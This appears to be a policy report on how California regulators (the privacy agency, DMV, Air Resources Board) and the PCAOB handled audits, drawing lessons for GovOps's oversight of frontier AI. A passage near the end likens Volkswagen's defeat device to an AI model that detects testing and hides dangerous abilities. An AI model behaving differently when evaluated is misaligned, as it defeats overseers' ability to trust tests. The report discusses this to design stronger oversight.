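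Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal floor would let California add embedded evaluators to whatever Congress required, while a ceiling would prevent that. Under a ceiling, AB 1's evaluators and Cal OES's shutdown orders would be most likely to be blocked, since they impose the most on developers. SB 813 might survive because it only offers a title to organizations that ask for one. Trump's 2025 order also directed the drafters of a federal law to exempt states' own purchasing and use of AI. Such a law could leave GovOps free to set conditions for the AI that California buys, as it did before SB 813, but remove most of its influence over how developers build AI.

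## The California Privacy Protection Agency: a new body writes audit rules

California recently had a new regulator write technical audit rules. In November 2020 the state's voters passed Proposition 24, which strengthened California's consumer privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to carry it out. IAPP's *California adopts cybersecurity audit rule outlining reasonable cybersecurity* explains that the measure also obliged the agency to require cybersecurity audits of businesses whose use of personal information poses a significant risk to consumers. The agency had to decide who counts as an independent auditor, what evidence an audit needs and what the state gets to see. GovOps would face much the same decisions for frontier models.

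### Seven years and five months

The CPPA's rulemaking page, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, gives most of the dates from 2023 on.

| Date | Step | Time since the vote |
|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2020 | Voters pass Proposition 24 | |
| March 2021 | State officials appoint the first five board members | 4 months |
| October 2021 | The board names its first executive director | 11 months |
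| July 1, 2022 | The legal deadline for final regulations passes | 1 year 8 months |
| February 10, 2023 | The agency invites comments for the package containing the audit rule | 2 years 3 months |
| September 8, 2023 | The board discusses a draft audit rule | 2 years 10 months |
| November 22, 2024 | Formal rulemaking begins | 4 years 1 month |
| July 24, 2025 | The board adopts the rules | 4 years 9 months |
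| September 22, 2025 | OAL approves them | 4 years 11 months |
| January 1, 2026 | The rules take effect | 5 years 2 months |
| April 1, 2028 | The largest businesses must certify their first audits | 7 years 5 months |
| April 1, 2030 | The smallest must do so | 9 years 5 months |

Formal rulemaking took only ten months, even though the agency extended the comment period because of the Los Angeles wildfires. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025), the agency submitted the file on August 8, so the office used all 30 working days it had for review.

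Most of the delay came before the formal notice. The privacy agency spent more than two years largely on hiring and writing its first set of privacy regulations, which left out audits. It then spent another 21 months on drafts, public sessions in three cities and an economic assessment before publishing the notice. GovOps already exists, so it could skip some of the first stage, but it would still have to find people who understand frontier AI.

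The audit rule was more than three years late. In 2023 the California Chamber of Commerce persuaded a Sacramento judge to postpone enforcement of the agency's first regulations by a year because those were late too. An appeals court reversed the decision in February 2024, weeks before the postponement would have ended.

Businesses also got more time to comply. CPPA (2023) proposed giving every business 24 months from the effective date to complete its first audit. The final rule gives the largest businesses 27 months, those with revenue between $50 million and $100 million 39 months, and smaller ones 51 months. The agency reasoned that large companies could better afford to go first, and that the others would benefit from what auditors learned from those first audits. GovOps might consider the same approach, although the frontier developers that most need auditing can also best afford it.

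### What the rule requires

According to the security firm Coalfire, the audit rule covers businesses with more than about $26.6 million in yearly revenue that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 Californians. A retailer with $150 million in revenue and records on 300,000 Californians would therefore need an audit. For sensitive information, such as health data, the threshold is 50,000 people. A business that earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information needs an audit whatever its size.

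The retailer can hire an outside firm or use its own employees. Either way, the auditor must know cybersecurity and how to audit it, and must follow procedures that the auditing profession accepts. If the retailer uses its own employees, the highest-ranking auditor must report to an executive who doesn't run the cybersecurity program. That executive also sets the auditor's pay and conducts any performance review.

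The auditor then reviews 18 components of the retailer's security, including passwords, encryption, control of user accounts, software updates, staff training and plans for responding to a breach. The retailer and its contractors must provide the relevant information the auditor requests. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, in which the agency justifies the final text, stresses that the findings cannot rely primarily on management's assurances. The auditor must examine evidence, for example by reading system logs or testing whether former employees can still log in.

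The report describes the systems and policies the auditor examined, and the weaknesses the auditor thinks put personal information at greater risk. The highest-ranking auditor signs a statement that the audit was independent. The report goes to the executive in charge of cybersecurity. National Law Review notes that the company and auditor must keep the relevant documents for five years.

By April 1, an executive must certify to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor's decisions. But the lawyer Manes points out in *Independent Cybersecurity Audits Will Be Required for Significant Risk Under CCPA* that the company doesn't send in the report. A company with poor security therefore files the same certificate as one with good security. The agency can demand the report in an investigation, but only if it already has a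 reason to ask for it.

This is a sensible compromise for a small agency. The CPPA's *Economic Assessment* (2024) estimated that 25,352 businesses would need audits, and the agency's staff could not read that many reports a year. California has perhaps a dozen large frontier developers at most, so the state could read all their reports, and GovOps would have no good reason to copy this part of the rule.

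### How the drafters made cybersecurity auditable

The drafters left the hardest technical questions to the auditor. The rule lists what to examine but does not specify how strong encryption must be or how many user accounts to test. The auditor decides which of the 18 components apply and which weaknesses matter enough to report. The rule also sets no passing grade. It requires the company to assess its security, while a separate part of the privacy law requires that security to be reasonable. IAPP argues that the 18 components in effect define "reasonable".

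The rule names auditing standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, ISACA (an association of technology auditors) and the International Organization for Standardization, but only as examples. The Final Statement of Reasons confirms that the regulations incorporate no outside document by reference, so the agency doesn't have to reopen the rule whenever one of these bodies publishes a new edition. GovOps could draft its rules the same way.

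The rule also lets companies reuse earlier work, such as an audit based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, if it meets all of California's requirements. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advises clients to check whether their existing security certifications and reports can serve this purpose. Some businesses asked the agency to treat the use of a recognized framework as compliance in itself. The agency refused because a company can use a framework without any independent check. GovOps should expect the same request from developers that have passed an audit under the White House accord.

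Public comments improved the rule in some places and weakened it in others. The agency clarified that the password requirements apply only to companies that use passwords. It also dropped "zero trust architecture", a design in which a network trusts no user or device by default, from the list of components. The proposed rule would have had internal auditors report to the company's board of directors, and a board member certify that nobody had tried to influence the audit. After businesses objected, the agency made a more serious change and gave both roles to executives. An internal auditor who finds a problem that is expensive to fix may now have to report it to someone whose bonus depends on keeping costs down.

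This approach worked because cybersecurity already had trained auditors, several published frameworks and decades of documented attacks. Two competent auditors may disagree about how serious a weakness is, but they will check mostly the same things. Auditors of frontier models have much less of this to rely on, so GovOps could not safely leave as much to their judgment.

### Estimating the cost

The package counted as a "major" regulation, so the agency needed the fuller economic analysis. It hired outside economists, who wrote the *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024). An early version of the estimates put the cost of the first audit at $40,000 to $363,000 per business, depending on size and complexity, and the cost of the whole package at about $4.2 billion in its first year.

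By August 2024 the estimated first-year cost was $3.5 billion, including $2.1 billion for audits and $0.8 billion for the rules on automated decisions, according to CalChamber's *CMC comments on CCPA SRIA* (2024), a business submission that called these figures too low. The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but questioned several results. For example, the economists had described a 5.5 percent fall in statewide investment as "small", and then projected that investment would be nearly 36 percent higher by 2036. The department asked the agency to explain why privacy rules would have such large effects.

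In May 2025 the agency narrowed its draft regulations and cut its estimate of first-year costs by $2.25 billion, or 64 percent, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). The ten-year estimate fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, and audits make up 71 percent of the new total. Some of the savings are real, because the agency removed paperwork and expected each audit to take 25 percent fewer hours. But some of the first-year costs were only postponed, and smaller businesses will pay them later.

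Another part comes from a changed assumption. The economists had counted 30 percent fewer hours only for companies that already used a security framework. The agency applied that reduction to every company, reasoning that existing law already requires reasonable security, so they should all be using one. Many probably aren't, and their audits will cost more than estimated.

The benefits are even less certain. The agency raised its estimate of ten-year benefits from $186 billion to $282 billion after making the rule lighter and delaying it for most businesses. It expects the reduction in cybercrime to keep growing once the audits are fully in place, but that doesn't explain why a weaker rule would prevent more crime. GovOps could hire economists in the same way, but they would have even less data on what a frontier AI audit prevents, and GovOps staff would need to know enough to question their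 estimates.

The assessment was also optimistic about the state's own costs. It predicted that the rules would cost the CPPA and the Department of Justice $44,625 at the start and $66,035 a year after that, about half the cost of an average CPPA employee. In August 2026, less than five months before the first audit period was due to begin, *Administrative & Budget Update* (Chitambira, 2026) still listed developing an audit team among the agency's upcoming budget needs.

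### The retreat on automated decisions

The same package contained rules on automated decisionmaking technology, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Proposition 24 had required the agency to give consumers rights to learn about such software and opt out of it. The November 2024 proposal covered even software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, and extended to targeted advertising and the training of AI models.

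Business groups attacked this part of the package much harder than the audit rule. In February 2025, 18 state legislators sent a letter disputing the board's view that it could regulate AI, according to National Law Review's *CA Legislators Charge That Privacy Agency AI Rulemaking Is Beyond Its Authority* (2025). The lead signer confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted the letter (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency’s AI Rule*, 2025). The legislators had a fair point about training AI models, which does not closely match the ballot measure's wording. Their objection was weaker for AI that decides whether someone gets a job, since that is automated decisionmaking in any ordinary sense.

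The board told its staff to narrow the rules on April 4, 2025. Board member Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, warned that otherwise "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Newsom then wrote to the board that he was pleased with the decision. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* called the letter unusual and said Newsom had urged light regulation in it. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, described the revised rules as "cut to the bone".

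The revised rules cover only software that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, and only for significant decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, education and health care. The agency estimated that 5,233 businesses, about 10 percent of those under the privacy law, would have to comply. It removed the term "artificial intelligence" from the rules, partly to leave room for the Legislature to act, according to LaCasse in *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit*.

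Suppose a landlord's software scores applicants and an employee approves those with high scores. The landlord avoids the rules if the employee understands the score, has the authority to overrule it and considers other relevant information. An employee who only clicks "approve" doesn't meet this test, but the agency would have to find out what the employee does.

EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, argued that this definition ignores research showing that people rely too much on automated systems. A person may have the authority to overrule a score and almost never use it. The objection is strong, and it also applies to AI audits, where an auditor could approve a developer's own tests without seriously questioning them.

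A coalition of advocacy groups had defended the original plan in EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025). The coalition said the pressure was pushing the agency to abandon so much that it would fail its mandate. The letter also mentioned board member Vinhcent Le, whom the Speaker of the Assembly had replaced in January. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* also blamed industry, the governor and legislators, but traced the first doubts to Mactaggart. He had led the campaign that created the agency and also thought it was going too far, so outside pressure was probably not the whole explanation.

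The retreat did not satisfy the opponents. The board received another 575 pages of comments on the revised version, from 70 parties, and changed nothing in response, according to Perkins Coie's *CPPA Approves Cybersecurity, Automated Decisionmaking, and Risk Assessment*. After the board adopted the final rules 5 to 0, CalChamber (2025) said they would significantly harm the economy.

### Staff, money and the board

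Proposition 24 guaranteed the agency $5 million in its first fiscal year and $10 million a year after that, adjusted for the cost of living. The money comes from the General Fund, the state's main account. The agency also collects fees from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information about people who are not their customers.

| Fiscal year | Total | From the General Fund | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
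| 2024–25 | $14.2 million spent | $11.9 million | 52 authorized posts |
| 2025–26 | $16.6 million budgeted | $12.4 million | 53 authorized posts |
| 2026–27 | $19.7 million budgeted | $12.6 million | Nine new posts |

The agency had 47 employees in March 2025, 39 of them permanent, according to Chitambira's *Administrative & Budget Update* (2025). It had hired 16 of them in 2024, so many were new when formal rulemaking began. The agency also had work besides the audit rule. CPPA's *Administrative & Budget Update* (2025) shows that two of the posts requested for 2025–26 were for a system that lets consumers ask all data brokers at once to delete their records.

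The guaranteed money mattered because the agency was regulating companies with influence in Sacramento. Legislators could criticize its rules but could not easily cut its basic budget, because they may amend Proposition 24 only in ways that further the measure's purpose. The guarantee has paid for little growth, however. Of the $3.1 million increase in the agency's budget for 2026–27, only $204,000 came from the General Fund, and the rest came from data broker fees and a consumer privacy fund.

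The board has five members. The governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. The law calls for members with expertise in privacy and technology. Members may serve up to eight years, but whoever appointed them can remove them at any time, as under the plan for a Board of Frontier Models.

### What GovOps could copy, and what it lacks

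GovOps could borrow some of the CPPA's wording almost directly. Under AB 1405, GovOps's standards could require AI auditors who are not accountants to base their findings on evidence instead of management's statements, and require the lead auditor to sign a statement of independence. But GovOps could not make a developer's executives certify, under penalty of perjury, that they did not interfere with the audit. That duty falls on the company, and neither of the 2026 laws gives GovOps power over developers, whereas the CPPA can fine businesses that ignore its rules.

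The CPPA's experience suggests that Newsom's deadline will be hard to meet. The CPPA took two years and seven months to get from inviting comments to receiving OAL's approval. At that pace, even if GovOps had started on the day of the September 2026 order, it would finish its IVO criteria in April 2029, nearly two years after the governor's deadline. GovOps has a narrower task and could move faster. If it published a notice in January 2027 and took ten months over formal rulemaking, as the CPPA did, it would finish in November, in time for SB 813's deadline of January 1, 2028. But it would have to draft the criteria in weeks, and the CPPA took 21 months to draft its rules.

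In August 2026 the CPPA was still preparing to take over its own purchasing and waiting for its Sacramento office. GovOps's departments already handle purchasing and office space for the rest of the state, so GovOps could probably set up an audit office sooner. But that office would compete for attention with the agency's other work. The CPPA's leaders had one subject, so a five-year delay in the audit rule would have been an obvious failure. A GovOps secretary dealing with a failing computer project or a dispute over state workers' pay could postpone an AI rule with much less embarrassment.

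The secretary also serves the governor. When Newsom wanted weaker rules from the CPPA, he had to write a letter that reporters could read, and a board with three members he hadn't appointed had to vote in public. The board gave way on automated decisions, but Californians could see who had asked for what. A governor who wanted a weaker audit rule from GovOps could ask the secretary privately.

The same arrangement could make GovOps faster when the governor wants a strong rule. Newsom now appears to want one, and Becerra has promised one. But an audit rule for frontier models will need years of revision, probably under several governors. If the Legislature gives GovOps that job, lawmakers could reduce the risk by putting a small board with fixed terms in charge of the rule and funding its staff through fees on developers. Fixed terms would improve on the CPPA, whose members can lose their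 seats while a rule is still in draft.

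## Two California vehicle regulators: the DMV on self-driving cars and the Air Resources Board on emissions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is a closer match for GovOps than the CPPA, which had one subject from the day it opened. The DMV licenses drivers, registers vehicles and oversees car dealers, mostly through about 170 field offices, and in 2012 the Legislature also told it to decide when a car may drive itself. The California Air Resources Board regulates vehicles too, but it has its own engineers and laboratory.

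### How the DMV got the job

The original bill, in February 2012, would have had the California Highway Patrol write the rules for self-driving cars, according to the legal scholar Smith (2012). The Highway Patrol already wrote safety rules for school buses and trucks. By August, amendments had given the job to the DMV and left the Highway Patrol as an adviser.

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) barred anyone from operating a self-driving car on public roads, except for testing, until the DMV had approved the manufacturer's application. The manufacturer had to submit enough information and complete enough testing to satisfy the DMV that the cars were safe, so the DMV could keep a car off the market if it couldn't tell whether the car was safe. The DMV could also set performance standards, limit the number of cars, suspend permits and charge manufacturers for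 its costs. The 2026 laws give GovOps no comparable powers.

The statute allowed the DMV to seek outside expertise it lacked, and the department hired PATH, a transportation research program at the University of California, Berkeley. It also formed a steering committee with other state agencies and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. PATH's researchers knew the technology well, but they had no standards to pass on. Nowakowski and Shladover, in *Answering the Challenges of Regulating Automated Vehicle Testing and Development in California*, listed the lack of technical standards among the DMV's main difficulties, along with the federal government's long-standing responsibility for vehicle safety. Shladover (2014), in *Development of California Regulations for Testing and Operation of Automated Driving Systems*, added that there were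 no agreed testing procedures. GovOps is in much the same position with frontier models.

The DMV first wrote rules for testing self-driving cars, which were easier to write than rules for public use. The testing rules took effect in September 2014 and required a trained employee in the driver's seat, $5 million of insurance and reports of any accident. A department of lawyers and licensing staff could write them because the employee was there to prevent accidents. The Legislature wanted the rules for public use by January 1, 2015, but the DMV did not finish them until February 2018.

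### The test that nobody could grade

Under draft regulations the DMV published in December 2015, a manufacturer would have certified that its car met the safety requirements, and an independent testing organization would then have put the car through a set of common driving maneuvers (California DMV, *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations*, 2015). The DMV had been looking for such organizations since July 2014, and it asked PATH to arrange a peer review of the maneuvers.

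The draft also required every car to have a licensed driver ready to take over. Permits would have lasted three years, during which the public could only lease the cars and manufacturers had to report on them monthly. Newsom, then lieutenant governor, warned that the rules "may prove too onerous", according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

The California DMV had dropped the outside test by its next formal proposal. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) explains that many people at two workshops had doubted that a demonstration could give assurance of safety. The DMV concluded that it could not write pass/fail criteria for all testers to use, and that the results would be inconsistent without such criteria.

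Suppose the test includes merging onto a freeway. One tester tries it at noon and the car merges smoothly. Another tries it at rush hour, and the car waits so long for a gap that the drivers behind it have to brake. The second tester has to decide whether excessive caution is a failure, and how much caution is excessive. Even a car that passed every maneuver might do something terrible in a situation the test didn't cover.

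The DMV was probably right that one driving test could not show whether a car was safe, but it gave up more than it had to. Outside testers could still have checked whether a manufacturer had run the tests it claimed and whether its logs matched its summary. That narrow kind of audit needs no pass/fail criteria for driving.

The DMV relied on manufacturers to certify their own cars. To test without a driver, a company would certify under penalty of perjury that its cars met federal safety standards and had a communication link to a remote operator, among other things. It would also submit a copy of a safety assessment letter written for NHTSA, which had not yet settled how those letters would work. The department promised to review each application within ten days, enough time to check that the form was complete but little more. A false certificate could lead to prosecution, but that threat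 would not stop a company that sincerely overrated its car from signing.

The lighter process let a small program grow quickly. Eleven companies held testing permits in December 2015 and 23 in early 2017. By February 2018, when the driverless rules were approved, 50 companies held them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). The 2017 proposal raised the renewal fee for a two-year permit from $150 to $3,600 to cover the department's costs. If all 50 companies renewed, the fees would total $90,000 a year, less than the cost of one experienced engineer.

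In a 2014 post for Stanford CIS, Smith tentatively suggested an option between an outside test and a manufacturer's promise. Developers would publish an argument for why their cars were safe, which the public could scrutinize and independent experts could review. The DMV adopted something similar 12 years later.

### Counting disengagements

The DMV's testing rules required companies to report collisions within ten days and disengagements once a year. A disengagement occurs when a car's automated mode switches off because the system fails or the test driver takes over. The DMV published the figures, and journalists used them to rank companies by how far their cars drove between disengagements.

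Researchers have long doubted that the rankings mean much. Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and reports 10 disengagements, while another drives 100,000 miles in downtown San Francisco and reports 100. The first looks ten times better, but its cars might do worse than the second's in San Francisco. Companies also had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would look worse than one that let its cars carry on. A company could also protect its ranking by doing its difficult testing in another state.

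RSI Coalition (2017) also objected to the reports on legal grounds, arguing that the DMV had no authority to require disengagement reporting because it was unrelated to the safe operation of the cars. The argument was weak, because a system that hands control back to a person at a bad moment is plainly a safety matter. But opponents made it against a statute as broad as SB 1298, so GovOps should expect stronger challenges when it asks for test logs under SB 813, which hardly mentions them.

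The DMV dropped the reports in 2026. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they mixed real failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report a takeover only if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. The DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* (2025) set out the new timetable of monthly reports during testing and quarterly reports once the public can use the cars.

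The new measure is better, but replacing the old one took more than a decade, and the company still decides what counts as a malfunction. GovOps will be tempted to ask IVOs for similar figures, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, because they are easy to collect and compare. A developer could raise that share by choosing easier requests for the test.

### The Cruise crash

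On the night of October 2, 2023, the driver of a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked but ran her over. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Its software had mistaken the crash for a side collision, after which pulling over would have made sense.

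The next day, Cruise met the DMV and the Highway Patrol. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise told them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video, and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permit for public service, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) also announced that Cruise's permit to test without drivers was suspended.

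Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise filed the resulting report (Cruise, 2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The lawyers found that more than 100 Cruise employees received information about the dragging before the company met the DMV. Staff had planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". The lawyers thought a poor internet connection probably kept the DMV from seeing all of it clearly, and that the evidence did not establish that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. But they could not determine which video Cruise had shown. Later on the day of the DMV meeting, San Francisco's police, fire and transit officials watched the full video without interruption and asked about the dragging.

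The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, which the DMV could hardly have done in three months. But they did not interview the regulators, whose memories of the meetings differed from Cruise's. Smith (2024) also points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's, although GM was also a client. GovOps should expect the same difficulty with auditors, since a careful and honest report can still leave out whatever the client did not ask about.

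The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission then opened investigations, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. In November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A month later GM stopped funding its robotaxi business.

The DMV's enforcement powers worked much better than its means of getting information. It could stop a large company's driverless service in a day, and a request for a hearing would not have delayed the order. But it needed a tip from another agency to learn what more than 100 people at Cruise already knew. Legislators had tried to prevent this in SB 1298 by requiring cars in public use to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In this crash, the important evidence came after the collision. Cruise's car recorded that too, but the legislators had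 guessed wrong about which data a regulator would need. People writing rules on access to AI test records could easily make the same mistake.

### The 2026 rules

The DMV's new rules were approved on April 28, 2026, a year after the formal proposal and after two extra rounds of comment. They require every company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it can offer cars to the public. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles at each stage and heavy trucks 500,000.

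The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the 50,000-mile threshold came from data that earlier successful applicants had provided. This is a practical way for an agency without a laboratory to choose a number, but the threshold mostly reflects what companies were already doing. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every half million miles. A car that crashed ten times as often, or once every 50,000 miles on average, would still have a better than one-in-three chance of driving that far without a crash. The DMV knows that the threshold proves little by itself and says it will judge each application on all the evidence.

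Most of that evidence will come from the safety case, a structured argument that a car is safe, with the facts that support each step. The DMV accepted that no single standard covers automated driving, so each company has to explain which standards and methods it used. The explanation must cover cybersecurity, daily operations and the particular risks of machine learning, among other subjects. This requirement is the best idea in the rules for GovOps to copy, because the company, which knows the most, has to do the explaining, and the agency doesn't have to rewrite the rule whenever methods improve.

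The DMV weakened the safety case requirement after companies objected. Companies now submit a description of how the evidence supports the safety case, but not all of the evidence. They also no longer have to send an updated version within ten business days of a material change. The department can request more information, but its staff must first notice which part of a long, confidently written document needs checking.

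The DMV can now consult outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential. This brings back independent review nine years after the department dropped the outside driving test. This time the DMV chooses the reviewers, which is an improvement on letting companies hire their own, as SB 813 lets developers do.

The rules also give the DMV milder penalties than suspension. It can limit a company's fleet size, its vehicles' speed, and the areas and weather in which they operate. A regulator that can only shut down a business may hesitate to act on a moderate problem. GovOps will probably have the same difficulty, because it can only suspend or end an IVO's designation.

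In September 2025, officers in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Police can now send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company has to report to the DMV. *Regulatory challenges for road vehicle automation* (Shladover and Nowakowski, 2019) anticipated that responsibility for traffic violations would have to move from drivers to manufacturers. The notices hold companies accountable and give the DMV an ongoing source of observations from people who don't work for them.

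Companies logged more than 9 million self-driving test miles in California in the year to November 2025, and Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The Public Utilities Commission still regulates robotaxi services separately from the DMV, as Inside Global Tech notes, so the state's knowledge of these cars remains split between the two agencies.

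### A regulator with a laboratory

California created the Air Resources Board in 1967 to fight smog. Under the federal Clean Air Act, California is the only state that may set its own emission standards for new vehicles, and it needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to do so. Other states can then adopt California's standards. In 2025, Congress and President Trump cancelled three of the waivers, and California challenged the cancellations in court.

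The board's standards are mostly numerical limits, such as the grams of nitrogen oxides that a car may emit per mile. A technician puts the car on rollers and drives it through a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments analyze the exhaust. Two laboratories that test the same car should get similar results. The board therefore has the common pass/fail criteria that the DMV could not write, but it could draw on decades of research on smog and engines. Its first chairman, Arie Haagen-Smit, was the chemist who worked out how car exhaust turns into smog.

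Manufacturers run most of the emissions tests themselves and send the results to the board, which must certify a new model before anyone can sell it in California. So the board also depends on company data, but it can check it. Its engineers can repeat a manufacturer's test, borrow used cars from their owners to see how the emissions controls have aged, and invent new tests when a result looks wrong. In 2021 the board opened a new campus for this work in Riverside that cost more than $400 million.

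### How Volkswagen passed the test

The board had outside help in discovering Volkswagen's cheating, even though it had its own laboratory. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable analyzers in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, and drove the cars around California. The BMW generally stayed within the limit for nitrogen oxides. The Jetta exceeded it by a factor of 15 to 35, and the Passat by 5 to 20.

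The board had let the team test the cars at its laboratory, where both Volkswagens met the standard. The difference between the laboratory and road results was the first real clue. Hills, heavy traffic and cold weather can all raise emissions, so the difference did not prove fraud. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that it said would fix the cars.

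The board's engineers then tested repaired cars and found that emissions on the road were still too high. In the laboratory, they ran one phase of the official test repeatedly, past the test's normal end. Nitrogen oxide emissions kept rising, even though the exhaust system was by then hot enough to remove them. This ruled out a cold engine or a steep hill as the cause, and Volkswagen had no good explanation. The board and the EPA refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it provided one. On September 3, 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device, software that reduces emission controls outside the test.

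The software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and the length of the drive to detect when the car was being tested. The emissions controls worked fully only during tests, and on the road emissions were up to 40 times the limit. Nearly half a million of these cars were in the United States at the time of the admission.

People discovered Volkswagen's cheating by testing the cars in a way the company had not prepared for. Reading the certification papers would not have revealed it, because the test results were genuine and the company had left the software that detected the test out of its application. Repeating the official test would not have helped either, since the cars would have passed again.

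This was only partly a success for the board. It had been certifying these cars since the 2009 model year, but outsiders with a small grant were the ones who found the discrepancy. The board then had engineers who could tell when an excuse was false. Afterward, it and the EPA added tests that manufacturers could not predict.

### Judging audits without running tests

| | DMV | Air Resources Board |
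|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Approves cars before public use; can restrict or suspend a company | Sets numerical limits; certifies models before sale; depends on federal waivers |
| Expertise | Mostly borrowed from universities, other agencies and outside experts | Its own engineers and laboratory |
| Dependence on company data | Almost complete, apart from what police, other agencies and the public notice | Heavy for routine approvals, but it can test any model itself |
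| Speed | More than five years to write driverless rules; 22 days to suspend Cruise | About 16 months from the university's report to Volkswagen's admission |

The DMV acted against Cruise much faster than the board acted against Volkswagen, but the DMV had an easier case. Once it had the video, what had happened was clear, whereas the board had to disprove a series of technical excuses from a company that was hiding the cause. AI cases could resemble either one. A break-in like the attack on Hugging Face is similar to the Cruise crash, because victims notice it and can tell the state. A model that hides a dangerous ability during testing is closer to the Volkswagen case.

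That comparison is close because AI models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. An engineer has to write a car's defeat device, but a model might learn the behavior in training without anyone at the developer intending it, so the developer could honestly sign every certificate. Under SB 813, GovOps will mostly read about an IVO's methods, and it can't tell from even the best description whether the model behaved normally when the IVO tested it.

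GovOps may not need a laboratory to deal with this. It could pay a university, or a second IVO, to repeat a sample of assessments under different conditions, much as the board's engineers changed the official test. If the results disagreed, GovOps could ask about the specific difference, which is much easier than judging a report on its own. It could also seek help from a public AI testing team such as Britain's. But while the West Virginia engineers could measure a Volkswagen without anyone's permission, the versions of a frontier model most useful for testing, such as those without safeguards, are available only from the developer, so the Legislature would have to require developers to provide them.

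GovOps could arrange other checks without a new law. Under SB 53, reports of serious incidents go to Cal OES. GovOps could ask Cal OES to tell it, as far as confidentiality allows, when an incident involves a model that an IVO has assessed. An IVO that had recently found nothing wrong with the model would then have to explain what it had missed.

The power to withhold approval for sale is the hardest to replace. Volkswagen could have gone on discussing technical problems for years, but it stopped making excuses because it needed approval to sell its 2016 cars. A developer that gives an IVO or GovOps an evasive answer risks nothing comparable under the 2026 laws. If the Legislature wants GovOps to judge audits from documents, it should at least let some agency block a model's release until the developer has explained a suspicious result.

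## The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board: a regulator for auditors

The DMV and the Air Resources Board regulate companies that make a product. Under the 2026 laws, GovOps will instead supervise the people who check the product. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee the firms that audit companies with publicly traded shares, has done this kind of work since 2003. It is probably the best American model for a regulator of auditors. It began with a large profession and a full set of written standards, neither of which GovOps has, but it still had to replace its most important early rule after three years.

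### When auditors reviewed each other

Until 2002, accountants mostly regulated themselves. Their professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), wrote the auditing standards, and from 1977 the large firms reviewed each other's work every three years. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the firms, oversaw these reviews. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted the board to investigate whether firms were obeying independence rules, but the firms' section of the AICPA refused to pay.

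No major audit firm ever failed a peer review. In December 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after years of hiding its debts from investors with the approval of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a month later, Deloitte finished its scheduled review of Andersen, which did not cover the Enron audit, and gave the firm a favorable report. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing, so it risked losing a lot of income if it displeased Enron.

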